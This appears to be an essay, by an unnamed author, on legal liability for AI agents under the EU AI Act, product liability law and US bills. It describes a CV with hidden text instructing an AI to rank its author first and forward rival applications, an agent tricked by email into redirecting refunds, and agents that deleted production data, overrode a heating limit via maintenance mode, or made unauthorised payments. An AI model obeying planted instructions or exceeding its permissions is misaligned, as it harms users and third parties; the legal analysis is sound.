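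Enforcement is also divided by role. Where one company makes both the model and the agent, the Omnibus generally puts that company under the European Commission's AI Office but leaves its customers to national regulators. A complaint about a badly run shift-planning agent could therefore lead to one investigation in Brussels and another in Paris. The worker with the bad back would receive no money from either, because fines go to public funds. For compensation she would need another law, such as employment law or the EU's rules on defective products.

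### When a user takes on the maker's duties

Under the AI Act, a deployer's duties are fairly modest compared with a provider's, but a deployer can take on a provider's duties by changing what a system is for. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. Changing an agent's purpose may take only one sentence of instructions, whereas older software usually had to be reprogrammed.

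When this happens, the original maker stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the company that has replaced it. The 2024 text of Article 25(2) already required close cooperation in general terms. The Omnibus specified that this includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies, a warning about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. It also made refusing to help punishable by the same fines as other breaches of provider duties.

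However, an exception survived under which the original maker owes no help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Any maker of a general-purpose agent has an obvious reason to specify this. There is a fair argument that a company that never designed its product for hiring shouldn't have to support a customer who uses it for hiring anyway. But the exception means that the company with the heaviest duties may also have the least information about the system.

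### Ranking three hundred job applicants

A removals company in Lyon with 40 employees pays for a general office agent, which drafts its emails and keeps its calendar. The company advertises for a dispatcher and receives 300 applications. The office manager tells the agent to read them all, rank the applicants and send rejections to everyone outside the top twenty.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems intended for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. The Act exempts some minor tasks, so an agent that only sorted the applications by date of arrival would probably not be high-risk. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring 300 applicants on their experience and reliability is profiling.

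The company's duties then depend on what the agent's maker said about it. Suppose the maker's website advertises the agent as a way to "find your best candidates in minutes". Recruitment is then part of the agent's intended purpose, the maker is the provider of a high-risk system, and the removals company is a deployer. The company has to follow the instructions, put someone in charge who can overrule the ranking, tell all 300 applicants about the agent, watch for signs of discrimination and keep the logs. These duties are a nuisance for a small company, but manageable.

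If the maker's instructions, advertising and contract all clearly rule out recruitment, the removals company appears to have changed the agent's purpose and become a provider. A bare disclaimer would not always be enough under the Commission's draft guidelines. As a provider, the company would take on the duties in Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the official text. It would have to make the system meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, technical documentation, accuracy and resistance to attack. It would also have to run a quality management system, assess the agent's conformity with the Act, declare the result and register the agent. The company could carry out the assessment itself, but it would be assessing a model that it rents and can't inspect, and the maker would not have to give it any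 documents.

No removals company is going to do this. In practice, Article 25 means the office manager should not use the agent to rank applications, and should either buy a product made for recruitment or read them herself. Supporters of the Act can reasonably call that a success, but only if she knows about Article 25.

However, because the provider sets the intended purpose, one could argue under the Act's wording that a manager who ignores it has only misused the product, not modified its purpose. Article 25 then wouldn't apply to her, and neither would Article 26, because the agent never became high-risk. The most careless user would have the fewest duties, which can't be what lawmakers wanted. A regulator would probably treat a standing practice of ranking applicants as a change of purpose, but might hesitate over a single afternoon's use. The Commission planned guidelines for 2026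 on both deployers' duties and the value chain, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and they should address this question.

If the manager does all this in December 2026, she breaches neither article, because neither applies yet. She may still break other laws. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and discrimination law applies however an employer chooses its staff.

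### What applies now and what comes later

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 25 and 26, which had been due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that applying the rules without them would have raised costs unjustifiably. The delay weakens the argument that written duties are better because they guide people early, since agents were in wide use well before the rules for deployers applied.

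| Date | Rule | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people | Providers and deployers |
| 2 February 2025, weaker since 27 July 2026 | AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency (Article 50) | Providers, and deployers for certain content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-made sexual images without consent and on child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers |
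| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products, such as medical devices | Providers and deployers |

Even after the later dates, a high-risk system that was already on the market when the rules took effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Makers of agents often replace the underlying model within months, so they may soon lose the exemption if a new model counts as a significant design change.

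Article 4 reaches more users than any other rule now in force because it covers every deployer of any AI system, high-risk or not. It used to require companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July they need only "take measures to support" its development and don't have to guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers gave the burden on smaller companies as a reason for the change. A furniture shop in Lyon could probably comply by spending an hour showing its sales assistant what a prompt injection looks like and which refunds to question. That hour might prevent more losses than some of the more ambitious duties, so it is a pity that lawmakers weakened the article just as agents were spreading.

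The transparency rules affect the makers of AI systems (providers) more than their users (deployers). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, which reprints a Commission notice, explains that providers must inform people who are interacting with an AI system. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. So if a shop's agent writes to customers, the software company is mainly responsible for making sure they know it is an AI.

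The Act's bans apply to use as well as to sale. A debt collector that used an agent to frighten confused elderly people with invented deadlines would risk breaking the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, even if the maker had not foreseen that use. The European Commission considers these bans particularly relevant to agents and says makers may need to build in safeguards to comply with them.

### Ordinary agents and private users

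Most agents will stay outside Article 26 even after 2027, because booking travel, answering customers and writing code are not high-risk uses. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) lists an incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025. Coding isn't on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, so Article 26 would probably not have applied to whoever was running Kiro. The Omnibus added no duties specific to agents and mentions "Agentic AI" only once, in a list of codes for the bodies that inspect high-risk systems.

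The Act classifies AI systems by purpose, but the damage an agent can do depends largely on its access. An agent that suggests a mark for a school essay is high-risk, while one that can empty a company's bank account may not be. Classifying by purpose makes sense for protecting people from unfair decisions, which was the main concern when the Commission drafted the Act in 2021, but it is a poor guide to which agents might destroy data or lose money.

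The Act's deployer duties don't apply to people who use an agent for personal, non-professional purposes. This seems right for most household errands, such as booking a holiday. But if a mother has an agent rank applicants for a nanny job, and this counts as personal use, she needn't tell them about the agent or check it for bias, although those she rejects are no better off than applicants rejected by a company. Courts may read the exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice refused a similar exemption in data protection law to a man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath.

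The exemption even limits the new ban on sexual images. The rule on use applies to deployers, so a man at home who makes such images of a colleague purely for himself seems to fall outside it. His country's criminal law may still apply to him, and the ban still covers the company that sold him the software.

### Colorado and Vietnam

Colorado passed a law similar to the European approach in 2024 but has since replaced it. The 2024 law would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems and required annual impact assessments. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the old law was to take effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but retains the duties to disclose and keep records.

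The new law covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It applies from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. If the removals company were in Denver, it would have to give notice that it used such a tool. According to CFO Dive, it would then have 30 days after a rejection to describe the tool's part in the decision. The law also provides for human review and reconsideration, according to Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If a court counted each of 280 rejected applicants as a separate violation, the maximum would be $5.6 million.

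Colorado's test depends on how much the tool influenced the decision, so it seems to avoid most of the European question of whether the manager changed the agent's intended purpose. The law gives rejected applicants a chance to find out what happened and object, but it does less to make the employer careful beforehand, now that the general duty of care is gone.

Vietnam has moved faster than either. Its AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and covers the deployment and use of AI systems as well as their development and supply, according to the government's translation in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Systems that were already running have 12 to 18 months to comply, depending on the field, and may keep operating in the meantime if they pose no serious risks, according to LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An older system in Vietnam must therefore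 comply by about September 2027 at the latest, whereas the same system in the EU could stay exempt for years if nobody redesigned it.

### Does the Act ask too little of deployers?

Gardhouse and colleagues find it concerning that the Act demands comparatively little of deployers, who perhaps have the greatest ability to control an agent in use. Deployers choose the agent's tools, permissions and environment, yet their only relevant duties on performance are to monitor it and keep logs. The researchers conclude that the Act deals with deployers "only indirectly" on malicious use and hijacking, mainly through the duty to follow instructions. The Act does not require deployers to anticipate new ways in which someone might use their agents to cause harm.

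Suppose an applicant to the removals company hides white text in his CV telling any AI that reads it to rank him first and forward him the other applications. The maker of a high-risk recruitment agent must design it to resist such attacks, and the employer must follow the maker's instructions and monitor the agent. But if the instructions don't say that an agent reading strangers' documents should be unable to send email, Article 26 doesn't clearly require the employer to add that restriction itself.

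They also argue that makers must design for human oversight and tell deployers how to carry it out, but that deployers needn't do so. That last claim goes too far, because the Act requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that they can't ignore those measures. Their doubts about the measures themselves are more persuasive. The Act expects a stop button that halts a system in a safe state, but the office manager might press it only after 140 people have received the agent's rejection emails.

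Gardhouse and colleagues themselves provide part of the best reply on misuse. They accept that model makers arguably have far more leverage over misuse than deployers do, since model makers decide when to release new abilities, who gets access and what security to build in. Criminal law already covers a deployer who sets out to commit fraud.

For hijacked agents, the reply is that other laws apply besides the AI Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists several that may bind those who supply or run agents, including the GDPR, the NIS2 rules on cybersecurity and DORA, which covers financial firms. The GDPR matters most to small users. It requires security appropriate to the risk wherever an organisation handles personal data, such as the 300 CVs, whether or not the AI system is high-risk. An employer that let the agent reading those CVs send email to anyone would struggle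 to show that its security was appropriate.

That reply works well for recruitment but is weaker for agents that mostly handle money or code. NIS2 generally applies to larger organisations in listed sectors, and DORA does not apply to furniture shops. If the Leeds shop were in Lyon, the AI Act would require its owner to teach her assistant something about AI, but would leave decisions about the approval prompt for refunds to her.

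## The view that makers must design for misuse they can foresee

The owner in Leeds switched off the approval prompt, but she didn't decide how the agent would handle an emailed request to send refunds to a new bank account. The software company made that choice for her and all its other customers. People who hold this view want the law to focus on choices like the company's. They accept that users will sometimes be careless, and argue that a company that can predict the carelessness should design its product so that little harm comes of it.

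### One fix for every user

Suppose the software company has 10,000 subscribers, and each year one in 200 of them loses £1,900 to a thief who redirects refunds by email. Together they lose £95,000 a year. For £40,000, or £4 per subscriber, the company could make the agent ask for confirmation before it pays any new account. If the change stopped only half the thefts, it would save subscribers more than it cost within a year. If each subscriber instead had to spend an hour, worth £20, finding the right setting and testing it, their time would be worth £200,000 in total, and some would still get it wrong.

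Economists use the term "least cost avoider" for whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that this is generally the agent's developer, which chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards, and can spread their cost through its prices. The developer also tends to know more than any one user. By the time a thief robs the Leeds shop, the developer may have heard about the same trick from forty other shops.

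Another argument for this view is that makers can profit from leaving out safeguards. An agent that rarely interrupts is pleasant to use and easy to sell. If leaving out the confirmation wins the company 200 extra subscribers at £30 a month, it earns another £72,000 a year from a design that costs other people £95,000. Unless the company has to pay for some of those thefts, it has a financial reason to keep the design.

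Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, adds that lawsuits bring out information. Drug makers learn about some hazards only after a drug is on sale, and the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason to keep looking. Sharkey expects the same of AI companies, and thinks what they learn could help regulators write better rules. But lawsuits are slow. The best-known case on careless users of automation took more than six years to go from accident to verdict, and makers often replace an agent's model within months.

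### How American courts judge a design

American law recognises several kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a hairline crack that makes one bottle explode, and makers are liable for it even if they took every care. A design defect is a fault in the design itself. Agents seldom have manufacturing defects, because every copy of the software is the same. Herbosch explains that most harmful AI outputs come from training, so courts usually treat them as design defects, and the rules for those are closer to negligence.

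The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out Florida's two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in any other way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design. Neither test requires a product that can never hurt anyone. Sharkey reports that most American courts now use some form of the risk-utility test for designs.

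The consumer-expectation test is awkward for agents because it can become easier for the maker to pass as its product's reputation gets worse. An ordinary shopkeeper probably doesn't expect a stranger's email to redirect her refunds, but she might if newspapers often reported such thefts. The risk-utility test avoids this problem. In the Leeds example, the alternative design is the £40,000 confirmation step, and a court could ask whether it would have worked and how much it would have slowed the agent down. But the claimant would need an expert to answer those questions, and the fee could easily exceed the £1,900 the shop lost.

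A product can also be defective because its maker gave an inadequate warning. In Florida, a warning must make the possible harm clear enough that a reasonable person would take suitable care. The maker needn't warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about. A user who never read the warning usually can't claim its wording was inadequate, unless the maker's failings stopped them from reading it.

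Anyone suing over an agent faces two further obstacles. Courts have traditionally applied these rules to products, not services, and have often expected a product to be tangible. Sharkey thinks courts should treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on such a large scale, but the question is not settled. Most states also bar product liability claims for purely financial losses, so a shop in Ohio that lost its refunds would probably have to rely on its contract.

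Sharkey would extend liability to the laboratory that made the model. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court held that equipment makers could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. Sharkey infers that the maker of an image generator might owe a duty to build safeguards once it learns that people are adapting the generator to produce abuse images. This inference goes well beyond the decision, which concerned maritime law and equipment that required the dangerous part, whereas an image generator can work without producing abuse images.

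### When misuse defeats a claim

How misuse affects a claim against an agent's maker depends mostly on how predictable the misuse was. If a shop owner connects her refund agent to her gas kiln and the kiln explodes, the software company will probably owe nothing, because it had no reason to expect that. If she merely approves refunds without reading them, the company could have foreseen it. Her carelessness then doesn't defeat a claim over a defective design, though it may reduce what she recovers.

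A maker can also argue that the user's conduct was the only legal cause of the harm. This argument rarely succeeds when the conduct was foreseeable, since an injury can have several substantial legal causes.

States differ on how much a claimant's own fault reduces damages. In California, a user who was 67% to blame for her own injury could still recover 33% of her loss. In Florida, under a 2023 law, she would generally recover nothing because she was more than half to blame. Neither rule reduces the claim of a bystander who did nothing wrong.

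### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed, but requires an attentive driver. On that road it limited the car to 45 mph. McGee overrode that limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph, but the steering assistance stayed on. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt. The car had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but sounded no alarm and did not brake.

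McGee admitted that watching the road was his job. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had shut itself off 23 times because he wasn't paying attention. These "strikeouts" were supposed to last for the rest of the drive, but he could clear one by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another.

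Tesla's owner's manual said that Autopilot's steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let the driver use it on a two-lane country road. The victims' lawyers pointed out that by 2019 Cadillac's rival system would not work on unsuitable roads. Tesla replied that engineering guidance at the time left the choice of where to use such a system to the driver, and that the experts' real complaint was that Autopilot "does not prevent drivers from being irresponsible".

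In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the design and warning claims go to a jury. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes, and the judge found enough evidence that its design encouraged such complacency. According to Stempel (2025), the warning claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen.

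Tesla argued that everyone knows distracted driving is dangerous. The judge thought the proper question was whether everyone knows it is dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a crash. The same distinction could matter a great deal for agents. Most people know that they should check a bank transfer, but far fewer know that their agent can follow instructions in an incoming email.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee responsible for the rest. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The first two figures are Tesla's share of a total loss of about $129 million, since a defendant in Florida generally pays only in proportion to its fault. The victims had sued McGee separately and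 settled with him (Fortune, 2025).

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a blog post written as the trial began, says the case was the first fatal Autopilot case with a third-party victim. An earlier jury cleared Tesla in a case brought by a driver who had been drinking. Two trials prove little, but jurors may be more willing to blame a design when the victim had nothing to do with the misuse.

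The verdict may be overturned or reduced on appeal. Judge Bloom upheld it in February 2026 because the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups have asked that court to reject what they regard as a new duty to adopt non-standard car features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the Chamber's website.

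A company can behave badly enough to deserve punishment even when the driver deserves most of the blame for a crash. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), one of the briefs for Tesla, argues instead that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury mostly blamed the driver. Whether Tesla behaved that badly is a fair question for the appeal.

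Tesla's publicity also makes the case a less certain guide to AI agents. Tesla claimed in one commercial that the driver was only in the seat for legal reasons, and few makers of office software have claimed as much for their products. The 23 strikeouts are the more useful part of the precedent, because Tesla had recorded McGee's misuse and still let him continue. Many agent makers hold similar records. A company whose logs show a customer approving 400 payments in a row without opening one could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen careless approval.

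### What the European directive adds

The European Union's new product liability directive is more favourable to claimants than Florida law in several respects, but the 1985 directive still applies to products that reached the market before 9 December 2026. An agent already on sale may still come under the new rules if its maker substantially changes it, because the new directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

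The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) also avoids most of the American argument about what counts as a product. Its explanatory recitals treat software as a product, whether it runs on a laptop or customers rent it over the internet, but exclude mere information. It is therefore easier to apply the directive to an agent that wipes a family's photo archive than to a chatbot that gives the family bad advice.

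Under the recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Adding warnings doesn't make a defective product safe. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm that behaviour causes, so a company that built an AI agent has a weak defence if it argues that nobody told the agent to do what it did.

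Courts must presume that a product is defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. One example in the recitals is a product that lacks the logging required by law. The maker can rebut the presumption, but a claimant who can't see inside the agent is still much better off with it.

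The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, though an insurer that has paid them or an organisation acting for them may bring the claim. It covers death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, and damage to property or private data. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy, or financial loss on its own. A man whose AI agent books a non-refundable holiday for the wrong week therefore has no claim under the directive, even if the software was defective.

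### One fire, two possible victims

A householder in Antwerp lets an agent run her kitchen. A defect sometimes makes the agent switch on the hob at the wrong time. She has dismissed two alerts about this and left a cardboard box on the hob. One night the box catches fire and causes €100,000 of damage. Suppose a court would put 60% of the blame on the defect and 40% on her.

If the fire destroys her neighbour's belongings, Article 13(1) entitles him to the full €100,000 from the maker. The householder's carelessness doesn't reduce his claim, because he had no part in it. Whether the maker can then recover €40,000 from her depends on national law. The neighbour would also be entitled to the full amount under the same article if a hacker had exploited a security flaw in the agent to start the fire.

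If the fire destroys only her own belongings, Article 13(2) lets the court reduce her claim. With the 60/40 split, she would receive €60,000. But under the article the maker's liability "may be reduced or disallowed", and it sets no formula, so a stricter court could award her nothing.

| Victim | Maker pays the victim | Who bears the other 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, under the directive | €100,000 | The maker, unless it recovers the money from the householder |
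| Householder, under the directive | €60,000, if the court follows the split | The householder |
| Neighbour, under Florida's rule | 60% of his loss | The neighbour, unless he recovers the money from the householder |

If the householder has no money or insurance, the innocent neighbour still recovers full compensation in Antwerp but loses 40% of it in Florida. Under the directive's rule, Tesla would have owed the victims in the Benavides case about $129 million in compensation instead of $42.6 million.

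### Why a business may have no claim

An architecture firm in Ghent asks an agent to tidy its server, and the agent deletes drawings that will cost €100,000 to recreate. The firm has no claim under the directive, even if the agent was plainly defective, because the firm is not a natural person and the drawings were professional data.

An architect who works alone and has never formed a company is a natural person, but she still can't claim for the drawings. The rule for data is stricter than the one for physical property. If a defective agent ruined a laptop she used for both work and family life, she could claim for the laptop, because the directive excludes property only if its owner uses it exclusively for work. She couldn't claim for files she used for both. According to the recitals, lawmakers feared too many lawsuits over data.

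An owner may get no compensation under the directive even for private data if she can restore them for free from a backup, since she has lost nothing of value. A user who keeps backups will seldom need to claim for lost data.

The architects would have to rely on their contract with the maker or on national negligence law. The directive stops a maker from limiting its liability to an injured person by contract, but only for claims under the directive. The contract with the firm could therefore cap the maker's liability at, say, a year's subscription, if national law allowed it. This is a serious weakness for the view, because offices mostly use agents on data and money, and the directive works best for injuries and damaged belongings.

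### Open-source and modified agents

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a student publishes an agent as a hobby and it ruins a stranger's files, the stranger can't sue the student under the directive. But a company that builds the student's code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code. Software that costs nothing may still count as commercial if people provide personal data in exchange for it.

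Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability, much as a company can become a provider under Article 25 of the AI Act. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a danger. A firm that gave an email agent control of greenhouse boilers and sold the result would probably meet both conditions. It could still avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its modification hadn't affected. A hobbyist who made the same change for her own greenhouse probably wouldn't become a manufacturer, because the directive's definitions require a commercial activity.

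An agent's maker isn't responsible for a third party's tool merely because the agent can connect to it. But if the maker presents the tool as part of its own product, it can be liable for defects in the tool. A maker that runs its own shop of approved add-ons might find it hard to tell which rule applies.

### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would create a federal product liability law for AI. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill as "Introduced" in late August 2026.

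The bill would make a developer strictly liable for a product that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". It also counts financial injury as harm, so a customer whose refund went to a thief could sue. Neither the European directive nor most state product liability law would allow that suit. The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability under it.

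A deployer, which here includes private users, would be liable as a developer in two situations. The first is when it deliberately modifies the product in a way that alters its purpose or function, and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. The second is when it intentionally misuses the product, contrary to its intended use, and the misuse causes the harm. If the developer never specified an intended use, a court would infer it from the market the developer targeted and how it distributed the product. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a state bill from February, has a similar rule for deployers.

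The federal bill places few duties on users who are merely careless. If the Leeds shop were in Ohio, turning off an approval prompt that the software lets users turn off would hardly count as an unauthorised change, and the owner didn't misuse the agent on purpose. State negligence law could still apply to her where it didn't conflict with the bill. But if the software company were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the shop could have to pay everything the company would have owed. That would give businesses a good reason to avoid agents from companies that courts can't reach.

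Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* would require consumer-facing agents to be loyal to their users, protect their data, and show websites that they have valid authorisation, according to a short summary from his office. It would also limit commercial use of users' data and have the Federal Trade Commission keep a registry of trusted agents. In practice, these duties would fall on the companies behind the agents. The bill was still a discussion draft in June 2026.

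Much of the summary concerns competition, including a right for agents to use large online platforms. It also contains a promise to protect businesses and online services from misuse, but the main duty it sets out is to the user. A loyal agent can still harm other people, for example by pushing a stranger off a gym's waiting list to get its user a place.

### Can makers foresee enough?

AI companies object that nobody can foresee everything people will ask a general-purpose agent to do. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, also complained that the European directive does not clearly define a defect. It warned that greater liability would make investment in AI more expensive, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages*.

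A maker escapes liability under the directive if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control, although countries may remove this defence for certain products. The defence gets weaker over time for a company that can still update its agent, because a danger that nobody could discover at release may become common knowledge within months.

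This view is harder to apply to general-purpose agents. If a company sells an agent that can do almost anything, a claimant can say that almost any use was foreseeable, and the company could end up liable for almost any loss the agent causes. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the maker could foresee the type of failure, rather than the particular task. The software company could predict that an agent reading strangers' emails would meet a dishonest one without knowing anything about second-hand wardrobes. It would be much less reasonable to expect the company to know that a particular shop never gives refunds above £120.

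American courts may not go even that far. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026) quotes two law professors. Ryan Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers if judges see the technology as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while standards of careful practice are still forming. Anat Lior thinks the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy their models.

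### Would users stop taking care?

The other main objection is that people are less careful when somebody else pays for their mistakes. Herbosch gives the example of a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it anyway. Making only the developer pay would free the doctor of responsibility and might keep a useful but imperfect tool off the market. Herbosch concludes that the better users can understand the risk, the more responsibility they should bear, and that developers should therefore tell them about it.

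The law already largely deals with this when users harm themselves. The householder in Antwerp loses €40,000 of her own claim, and a business that loses its data may recover nothing from the maker. The objection has more force when a third party is hurt. The maker then pays the neighbour in full and may decide that suing a private individual for her share isn't worth it, so a careless householder may never pay anything.

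But liability can change a user's behaviour less than people expect. McGee risked death by taking his eyes off the road, which was a stronger reason to watch it than any court could have given him, and he still bent down to look for his phone. A longer lockout after each strikeout might have done more than the threat of higher damages, as one of the victims' experts argued. Liability probably has more influence on decisions people make calmly in advance, such as whether to connect an agent to a bank account.

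Careful users also bear part of the burden of protecting careless ones. A confirmation step for new bank accounts would barely trouble the Leeds owner. But a software company that had to pay for every theft might stop offering overnight refunds, and she would have to approve them at her desk again.

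## The view that some harms fit neither user nor maker

In the Leeds theft, the owner could have left the approval prompt on, and the software company could have required confirmation for new bank accounts. Some losses have no such obvious precaution. Suppose the owner lets a second agent run the shop's heating and asks it to cut the bill. She sets a minimum of 12°C and reads the agent's weekly reports. The maker has tested the agent on two winters of simulated weather. One freezing night the agent puts the boiler into maintenance mode, a setting for engineers in which the minimum doesn't apply. A pipe bursts and floods the bookshop next door, ruining £8,000 of stock.

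The owner didn't choose that method, and the maker had never seen the agent use it. A court applying negligence law would ask what either of them should have done differently, and might find nothing. The bookseller would then bear the loss unless he had insurance. British product liability law wouldn't help him, because it doesn't cover damage to business stock.

People who hold this view expect such cases to become common. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for the problem in 2004. As Krook (2026) summarises the reasoning in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, manufacturers normally answer for defects because they control how their products behave. If a machine acts in ways its manufacturer can't foresee, the argument goes, society must either ban it or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what it does.

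Krook extends this to users, who can't predict how an agent will act even though they wrote its instructions. The agent may make an error, or follow instructions a stranger has hidden in a web page. This unpredictability makes negligence hard to prove, since the victim must normally show that a reasonable user would have foreseen that kind of harm.

Agents can also hire people. On the site RentAHuman, Krook found an agent advertising for someone to hand a man named David a cold Pepsi outside a Barcelona club. If the errand had been to deliver stolen goods, the courier might not have known about the theft, and David might never have asked for it.

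### Yao's three kinds of interaction

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) argues that the common law can already deal with most of these harms. Courts have long divided responsibility among people who act together, and Yao wants them to apply the same rules to these harms, based on how the harmful step relates to the user's plan. The framework borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on shared plans. Yao claims only that users often rely on software as if it shared their plans, not that it really does.

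When a person uses a system purely as a tool, they control each step, as with a calculator. If a faulty calculator leads a builder to order the wrong beam, the ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply.

In collaborative planning, the user usually sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. When he told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

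Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor. Someone who asks a contractor for a result, without controlling the method, generally isn't liable for the contractor's negligence. On this approach, Heyneman wouldn't automatically be liable for how the agent did the task. The developer or deployer might be liable if the agent could make large commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts, he could share the blame.

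In other collaborations, the AI gives advice and a person acts on it. A lawyer whose filing cites court cases that ChatGPT invented should have checked them, but Yao would put some responsibility on a developer whose product presented them as genuine.

In autonomous drift, the agent abandons the user's goal for one the user never endorsed. Yao's example, based on lawsuits against Character.AI, is a companion chatbot that begins encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm although nobody told it to. The legal model is an employee who leaves his work for personal business, such as a driver who takes the shop's van fishing. The user is then no longer responsible, and the developer is strictly liable for a design that let the system drift without checking back with the user.

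To tell drift from collaboration, a court would read the agent's log for a goal the user had set and a chain of steps connecting that goal to the harm. It would also check whether the harmful step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent should have asked first because the step was irreversible or affected a third party. One incident may include both drift and collaboration. If the log is missing or incomplete, Yao would let the court hold that against whoever controlled the log.

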